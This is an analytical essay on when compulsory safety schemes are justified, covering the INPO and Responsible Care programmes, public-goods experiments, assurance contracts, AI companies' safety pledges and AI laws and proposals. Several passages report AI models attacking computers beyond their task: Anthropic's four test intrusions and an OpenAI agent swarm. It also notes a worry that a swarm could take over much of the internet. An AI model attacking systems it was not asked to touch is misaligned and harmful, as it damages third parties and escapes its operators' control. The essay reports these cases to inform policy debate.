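The total risk from ten separate plants is roughly the sum of their individual risks, since each test removes about the same amount of danger. The situation would be closer to a weakest-link problem if the plants shared a computer network and an intruder who got into one could control them all.

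People have the least reason to free ride in a weakest-link scheme, even though compulsion looks most urgent there because any one person can block everyone's safety. Suppose that joining costs 4 and brings each operator 10 if all ten join, but nothing if anyone stays out. If nine have joined, the tenth gains 6 by joining. In the original river scheme, the tenth would have been 3 better off staying out. Hirshleifer concluded that people come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, a later study, reports that experiments strongly confirmed that free riding is lowest in weakest-link schemes and highest in best-shot ones.

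The last person refusing to help build a flood wall is probably not an ordinary free rider. They may live on a hill, doubt that the wall will hold, be unable to afford their section, or want the others to pay them. The arguments for compelling free riders do not apply to most of these people.

If safety depends on the best performer, most refusals make no difference. Ten operators need only one good antidote, so compelling all of them to look for it could waste much effort, though a few independent attempts may be worthwhile. However, everyone may wait for someone else to start. Paying the most capable operator to find the antidote would make more sense than forcing the least capable to join in.

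A weakest-link refusal can be disastrous for others without harming them. A landowner who leaves a gap in the flood wall does not create the flood, and the neighbours would have had no protection if nobody had built anything, whereas someone who knocks a hole in the finished wall harms them. The landowner's refusal may well be serious enough for Mill's exception, but the case for compulsion is that the neighbours badly need help, not that the landowner has attacked them. Members of the shared computer network can instead disconnect the careless operator.

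### Losing business to a refuser

An operator that skips an expensive test can charge less than rivals who pay for theirs. Mill would not have counted the rivals' lost sales as a wrong, even if the rivals call them a harm. He wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and that society should interfere only if the person succeeds through fraud, treachery or force. An operator commits fraud if it tells customers that its plant has passed a test it never took, but the rivals have no complaint on their own behalf if customers know that the plant is untested and buy anyway.

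The people downstream may have one, however, if the pressure leads rivals to cut their own safety measures. Suppose one operator stops testing, and two others then drop their tests to match its prices. The first refusal raises the chance of at least one disaster from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, and the other two raise it to 6.5 percent, so most of the added danger comes from plants the first refuser doesn't own.

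*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several companies race to develop a powerful technology. Each company chooses a level of safety, and more safety means slower progress. Cutting safety improves a company's chance of winning, but it also encourages the others to cut theirs. The model may not hold where customers avoid unsafe suppliers, because cutting safety could then lose the race. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, finds wide agreement among papers on AI competition that it undermines precautions. The papers disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

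A libertarian could reply that each rival decides for itself whether to drop its tests. Nozick would not let people restrict their neighbour because someone else might later do wrong. This seems right about who deserves punishment, but a legislature that can foresee the pressure to drop tests doesn't have to wait for three plants to become dangerous. It can require adequate tests from all ten, so that no operator can gain by dropping them.

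A rule that applies only to some companies may not work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules for the specialists alone can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both groups make it safer and better than it would be without rules. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to ask which companies a scheme must cover before assuming that partial coverage is better than none.

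None of this supports compelling an operator that has found a cheaper but equally good test. Its low prices will push rivals to use cheaper tests too, which harms nobody downstream. The argument is stronger for making everyone wait for test results, because in a race a careful company may lose the whole market just by waiting.

### Dangers that a joint scheme creates

Some safety doubters believe that a joint scheme would add to the danger, for example by giving all its members the same blind spot. Suppose that ten operators run one plant each, and that any test has a 5 percent chance of missing a serious defect. A miss raises the yearly chance of disaster at each plant that relies on the test from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1.9 percent, whether all ten operators use the same test or each uses a different one that fails independently.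 But the chance that two or more plants fail in the same year is about 1 in 1,200 with the common test and 1 in 5,900 with separate ones. The common test therefore makes several failures in one year about five times as likely, which matters most if the emergency services can cope with only one.

Separate tests also make mistakes easier to discover. If a dissenter's method finds a fault in a valve that the common test has passed, everyone who uses that valve learns about the fault.

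Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The tests caused the damage by directing models to attack targets and letting them reach real ones. A regulator that orders more tests must also check whether those tests are safe.

Leaks are another danger. A central body's reports on the weaknesses of ten plants would be a more attractive target for a saboteur than any single plant's files. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its approach is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions. This exposes less than full publication would, but the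 operators still have to trust the evaluators.

Finally, a scheme may delay improvements. Suppose an operator has found a repair that would cut its plant's yearly risk of disaster from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, but a committee needs six months to approve it. The plant has about a 1 percent chance of disaster in the meantime. Refusing to wait would make people downstream safer, provided the repair works.

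Supporters of the scheme can answer most of these objections by comparing it with the alternative. With a common test that has a 5 percent chance of missing the defect, the river's yearly chance of disaster is 1.9 percent, compared with 18.3 percent if nobody tests. Shared blind spots are therefore a good reason to let a dissenter use a different method, but not to exempt it from testing. The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to avoid collecting unnecessary details than to avoid reporting urgent dangers.

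### Refusing only to join

It is hard to see how an operator endangers anybody by refusing to join the scheme if it has passed an independently checked test, waited for the result and warned others of every danger it knows about. The operator might stop testing next year, when nobody has the power to discipline it, but a member could lapse too, and a law can require yearly tests from members and nonmembers alike. If only the scheme has competent testers, it can sell tests to nonmembers, and if it refuses to, the scheme is keeping the operator's plant untested.

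Mill defended people's freedom to unite for any purpose that does not harm others, provided they are "not forced or deceived". He accepted licences for selling alcohol, which the authorities would grant only to people of known good conduct and could withdraw after repeated disorder. But such a licence depends on the seller's behaviour, not on membership of an association of publicans.

A safety body may still need members to pay into a shared clean-up fund or obey orders in an emergency. Those demands need their own justification, and an emergency order can bind outsiders without making them members. The table matches each demand to the argument that best supports it.

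| Demand | Does refusing endanger third parties? | Best argument for compulsion | What a dissenter could offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a danger in its own plant | Yes, if a warning would let them protect themselves | Harm principle | A direct warning to those at risk |
| Reporting a danger found elsewhere | It leaves them in danger but does not create the danger | Mill's exception for failing to prevent grave harm | A prompt warning by any route |
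| Sending routine reports | Usually not | Fair play or a fair vote | A summary without trade secrets |
| Being tested | Yes, if the plant may be dangerous | Harm principle, with the neighbours' need for proof | A private test that outsiders check |
| Waiting until tested | Yes, if the plant may be dangerous in the meantime | Harm principle, mainly where the damage would be irreversible | Closing only the dangerous part |
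| Joining a particular body | No, if the operator has met the safety demands above | Fair play or a fair vote | Meeting the same standard from outside |

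## Whether compulsion is needed

Most arguments for making people join a safety scheme are much weaker if milder means would work as well. A strict libertarian would oppose compulsion even if everything else failed, but anyone less strict has to look at the evidence on whether milder means work. Two American industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

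### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utilities that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, though no law requires membership. INPO monitors operating data, sends inspectors to each plant and passes on what they learn. The chair of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO keeps these reviews private, and top executives from every nuclear station take part, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

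Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. An INPO executive explained the idea in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), saying that a significant event at any plant, including a newcomer's, creates trouble for the whole industry. Public trust in nuclear power is therefore close to a weakest-link good, which gives people less reason to free ride than any other kind.

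Operators also have financial reasons to join INPO. Devanney argues in a blog post that the federal law on nuclear liability in effect makes plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Camacho reports more cautiously that insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If Devanney is right, membership is barely voluntary, because an operator that can't get insurance can't run a reactor. Locke's defence of voluntary schemes assumed that outsiders keep their own options. But insurers have their own good reason to want inspections, since they would have to pay for an accident. Outsiders have a stronger complaint if insurers refuse them even when they can prove by other means that they are just as safe.

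INPO can also call on the regulator. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's members thus chose their inspectors knowing that the government could close a plant that ignored them.

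American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by 2010. Camacho adds that the country has had no nuclear accident since. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the NRC oversaw the same plants throughout. Every operator also belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about comparison in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, applying it to any programme that nearly every firm in an industry joins at once.

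More reactor companies may soon be outside INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that INPO's model might not suit small reactors, and that it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee them. This could be honest doubt or a wish to avoid the expense. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because its chair trusts the industry's own safety culture. But if INPO works well partly because operators fear the NRC, the NRC can't safely reduce its oversight on the grounds that INPO works well.

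### A chemical industry code without outside checks

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the US industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a firm had to cut. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

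King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were wary of concluding that membership made firms worse, though they found no evidence that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 the pace of improvement rose among non-members but not among members.

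Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that firms chose whether to join, and that those that joined may have had pollution that was harder to cut. Too few firms joined or left during the study for the second comparison to show much either. In their own study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emitted. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the others, slightly more than the average plant cut in a year.

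The association required outside certification from 2005, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*), though accidents are rare enough that they could easily have missed a modest improvement. One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a firm follows the required practices, but the original codes let each firm choose its own targets. The reformed audits in Gujarat, which did reduce pollution, measured each plant against a legal limit.

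King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", as INPO had from the NRC. Comparing INPO with Responsible Care supports this, but the nuclear and chemical industries also differed in other ways. Rees noted that nuclear power had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so each could watch the others more easily and had less to gain from neglecting safety. Responsible Care may even have suited free riders, who could enjoy the reputation of membership without doing the work, and the number of members would not have shown this.

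### Elected leaders in the laboratory

Experiments, unlike industries, can change one rule at a time. Hamman and colleagues put people in groups of nine and gave each person 100 tokens a round. A token was worth 1 to a person who kept it, but if contributed it was worth 0.15 to every member of the group, or 1.35 in total.

| Who contributes all their tokens | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
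|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| One person | 15 | 115 |
| Four people | 60 | 160 |
| Eight people | 120 | 220 |
| Everyone | 135 | – |

When each person decided alone, contributions fell to about 1 percent of the tokens by the twentieth round. Letting people exchange messages before each decision initially raised contributions to over 80 percent, but contributions later fell to about 13 percent. Other groups had to elect an allocator each round to decide how much every member contributed. Their contributions averaged more than 85 percent in every round after elections began.

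Voters in these groups could see how much each candidate had given in five earlier rounds without an allocator, which made it easier to pick someone generous. The two least successful groups began by electing the member who had given least. Both later had allocators who made four members contribute everything while the other five gave nothing. In one group this was the most common outcome. Its allocator had proposed the plan in a message, noting that "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4", and four others agreed. The exploited members got 60 tokens each, when they would have had 100 with no scheme.

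Allocators exploited a minority in only 3.4 percent of their decisions, but elections were a poor remedy. Voters re-elected allocators who had exploited a minority 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who had exempted only themselves. An allocator can stay in office by sharing the proceeds with a majority, but one who exploits everyone else has no supporters. People compelled to join a safety scheme would therefore need both a vote and limits on what a majority may demand of them.

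Nobody in those groups could refuse the allocator's authority. In Hamman and colleagues' second experiment, each person chose every round whether to accept it, and those who opted out still shared in whatever the group produced. Six groups made the choice without exchanging messages and contributed only 11.4 percent of their tokens. Six others could exchange messages and contributed 60 percent on average. Three of these six reached full contributions in most rounds, while cooperation collapsed in others. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl had studied a similar choice in 2009, with a body that could impose sanctions instead of an elected allocator.

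The successful groups typically agreed that the allocator would take everyone's tokens if all nine members opted in, and nobody's if anyone stayed out. In one group, two members never opted in to the allocator's authority but contributed all their tokens anyway, much like an operator that meets a scheme's safety standard without joining. The experiment is little guide to how people who doubt the benefits of a safety regime would behave, because the players knew exactly what contributing would achieve.

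### Contracts that depend on other signatures

The successful groups had in effect made an assurance contract, which binds those who sign only if enough others sign too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. Some people may stay home because they fear too few others will help, and others because they hope to free ride.

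The mayor can reassure people who fear that too few others will join by promising that work will start only if enough people gather at the town hall. To stop free riding, the mayor must make the work conditional on everyone coming, so that no one can stay at home and still have a dike. But then a single absence leaves the town without protection from flooding. Someone who expects others to stay away won't think even the walk to the town hall is worth the trouble, so a plan that everyone wants can fail because people expect it to.

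Tabarrok proposes that a promoter pay everyone who signed if the contract fails. In the river scheme, a promoter might offer a contract that takes effect only if all ten operators sign, and pay each signer 1 if any operator refuses. The table shows what one operator gets.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The operator signs | 6 | 1 |
| The operator refuses | 0 | 0 |

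Signing is now the better choice whatever the others do. If all ten operators value the scheme and understand the offer, all ten sign and the promoter pays nothing. The promoter could charge a fee if the contract succeeds, and competition between promoters should keep that fee low.

The result changes if the contract needs only eight signatures. An operator that expects eight others to sign gets 8 by refusing and only 5 by signing. The likely outcome is that eight sign and two free ride, and every operator would like to be one of the two. A lower target makes the contract less fragile but leaves the last free riders outside it.

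Honest holdouts cause more trouble, because one of them can defeat a contract that needs all ten signatures and leave the promoter owing 9 to the others. A holdout that expects somebody else to refuse might also sign to collect the payment. Promoters therefore need a good idea of how much people value the scheme. In one of Tabarrok's examples, a large group's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The most profitable contract requires about half the group to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time, even though the good costs nothing to produce. When valuations in a group of 100 cluster around the average, the promoter does best by requiring all 100 signatures. The contracts are thus most promising where people want much the same thing, which fits Schmidtz's view that a group without honest holdouts doesn't need compulsion.

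These are theoretical results, and Tabarrok limits them to goods with a fairly definite size, such as a dike or a lighthouse. A safety scheme whose standards change every year is harder to write into a contract. Somebody must also check that signers keep their promises, and a court may have to force them to. Liberals can accept this force because the signers agreed to it in advance.

The next table gives a rough judgment of which dissenters each arrangement could persuade to take real precautions. Tabarrok's payment makes an assurance contract more reliable, but it doesn't persuade any other kind of dissenter.

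| | Industry code without checks | Inspections backed by insurers and a regulator | Elected authority that people may refuse | Assurance contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, if the group can talk first | Only if every signature is needed |
| Person waiting for others to join | Only if they trust the others to comply | Yes | Often, if the group can talk first | Yes |
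| Honest holdout | No | Only by making refusal expensive | No | Only if others pay them |
| Safety doubter | No | If inspectors accept other methods | Only if they trust the leader's judgment | If it lapses when the scheme doesn't work |
| Objector on principle | Yes, if they favour the precaution | If they can prove their safety without joining | They may contribute without joining | Yes, if they favour the precaution |

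### Promises made by AI companies

Leading AI companies have made many voluntary safety commitments since 2023, and researchers have begun to measure how well the companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

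The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, meaning the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some of these companies may have had good security they preferred not to describe, and most of the promises did not require them to publish anything. High scores can also mislead, since companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images partly because those that made no such models passed automatically.

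Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This looks better than the record of Responsible Care, but it may only mean that companies with more to publish were more likely to join. Wang and colleagues did not test whether membership changed what companies did.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18.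 A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. These scores measure what companies promised, and a company could do more or less than its framework required.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to dangerous limits. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the overall grades: C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a fail for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades depend on the experts' standards, but the changes to the pledges are visible in the companies'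 documents.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings made up slightly less than half of all changes. The companies published explanations for eight of the revisions. Those explanations omitted 30 percent of the changes and described another 34 percent only in general terms. They were also less likely to identify weakenings clearly than improvements. Language models did most of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

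This is good evidence against relying on companies to write their own promises and report on themselves, but weaker evidence that only compulsion would work. The White House commitments included no system for checking whether companies kept them, and Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks largely lacked independent oversight. AI companies have therefore tried something closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, although California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the frameworks.

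Some of the weakened pledges to pause depend on what competitors do. A company that would pause if its rivals did is much like the hockey player who would wear a helmet if everyone else wore one, and an assurance contract might persuade it to commit. But a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is less careful has almost the opposite effect, because one company's retreat frees the others from their pledges. An assurance contract would bind a company only once enough rivals had signed, and the company could not then leave just because one of them had broken its word.

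## Compulsory testing and reporting for frontier AI developers

The leading AI companies have not announced a contract of this kind, and antitrust law might forbid one that slowed their work. Legislators have begun to compel frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to reveal how they handle serious risks. The laws in force in California and the European Union (EU) mostly require developers to test their own models and report on them. Proposals in Massachusetts and in Congress would send in outside evaluators, and one of them would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval.

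### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

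These are reporting duties, the second lightest of the five demands a regime can make. SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a company with an undemanding framework only has to follow that framework. But a company now breaks the law if it breaks its published promises, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days if it materially changes them. That should discourage the unexplained weakening that Zhu found in companies' frameworks. However, the law defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so Anthropic's four intrusions into other organisations' computers probably would not have counted.

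New York has passed a similar law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes also requiring developers to publish regular reports on their overall risks and engage independent evaluators.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission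 can also examine models and, if necessary, order developers to withdraw them, but developers do not need its permission before release.

### A code that companies may refuse

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three. Meta declined to sign any, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

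Refusing did not exempt either company from the law. Under the Act, a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The statute thus provides for equivalent compliance. It treats refusing a precaution differently from refusing to join, because Meta can reject the code but must still test its most capable models.

Of the two routes, staying outside the code is harder. In its guidelines, the Commission tells companies that do so to explain their methods, for example by comparing them with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Some extra work is reasonable, since officials already know what a signatory has promised to do. But if officials treated every departure from the code as a failure, they would be making the code compulsory, and Meta's complaint that it exceeds the Act would be strong. After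 four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will do this.

SB 53 has a smaller provision of the same kind. California may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as an adequate substitute for its own, and companies can then follow the federal rule instead.

### Proposals in Massachusetts and Congress

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This would move developers from reporting to outside testing. Letting developers hire their own evaluators may make the assessments unreliable, as Gujarat's audits were while the plants hired their own auditors. Massachusetts could adopt the reforms that worked in Gujarat.

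*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July 2026, with duties that varied by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments among those duties. The original version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards.

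Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A published licensing law would formally demand more of companies than any voluntary framework, but a company might prefer it to an official's unexplained order because it could read the standard in advance and challenge a refusal.

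The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

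| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Heaviest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Reporting |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable | Testing, with withdrawal as a last resort |
| Massachusetts proposal | Proposed | Big AI developers | Outside evaluation every four months |
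| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Proposed | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation, with power to block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers of advanced models | No release until approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | No use or release below the standard, and limits on the growth of capabilities |

No measure in the table compels a developer to join a private association, which would be the hardest demand to justify. However, FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations. If those organisations could in practice decide which models reached the market, Congress would need to supervise them more closely than Texas supervised its boll weevil foundation.

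Where a test takes place matters as much as who conducts it. Anthropic's four intrusions happened during tests, before any question of release arose, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented any of them. SAFE's rules on internal use fit the harm principle better because they apply where the danger first occurs.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration prefers promises from AI companies to legislation. On 29 September 2026, the president and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

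The two-page accord describes four layers of protection.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

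The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord includes a statement that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January deadlines for standards and board committees. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. An auditor can check a control only against some standard, so a company could meet the December deadline and still learn little from the audit.

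The accord has outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked for most of its history, but no regulator with power to act on what they find, and any of the six signatories can leave. The accord does show that leading developers who oppose particular laws do not necessarily object to outside scrutiny.

### What Amodei proposes

Of all the heads of frontier developers, Amodei has made the most detailed case for compulsion. In January 2026 he was cautious about it. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warns that government action can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks", and grants some chance that the skeptics are right.

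By September, Amodei wanted more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that safety work needs time to keep up. It also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

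His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same.

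*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

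The shorter wait is what one would expect of a company facing a collective-action problem, though it could look like hypocrisy. If rivals don't wait, Anthropic loses ground with each extra day and does little to slow the field. Still, a company that thinks 60 days are necessary for safety is accepting some danger to third parties by waiting 14, whatever its rivals do.

The incidents show that current models can attack systems that nobody asked them to attack. This is a good reason to require tests, but a weaker reason to require a waiting period of a particular length. A 60-day wait is useful only if evaluators can find problems in 60 days that they would miss in 14, and if companies can then fix those problems.

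Delay would also harm some patients if AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects. He recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A speed limit could still be justified, but legislators would have to weigh the harm to patients as well as the burden on six rich companies.

### Who objects

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March 2026, responded to the September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they were the frontier, so they could do this by agreeing not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him refusing to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, and questioned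 whether METR, the evaluator that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, is independent. He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (interview reported in CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks raises several different objections. He doubts the danger, which makes him a safety doubter, and he may be right about how large it is. He also prefers liability, which implies that milder means are enough. Liability works well for ordinary damage, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has reason to prevent it. But if a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $400 billion of damage, the expected damage is $4 billion, while the company can expect to lose at most $0.5 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. It would save money by refusing a $1 billion precaution that removed the whole risk.

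Amodei would keep liability and add regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage against letting companies escape liability merely because they complied with an AI law. This answers Sacks's worry that an approval process would replace liability, but not his worry about approval itself.

Other opponents of new laws also put responsibility on the companies. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and warned about competition with China. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and notes that any bill must survive a possible presidential veto. A national rule might not reduce the danger if it shifted progress to developers it could not reach, such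 as those in China. Amodei shares part of this concern and wants the United States to keep its limits on exports of advanced chips.

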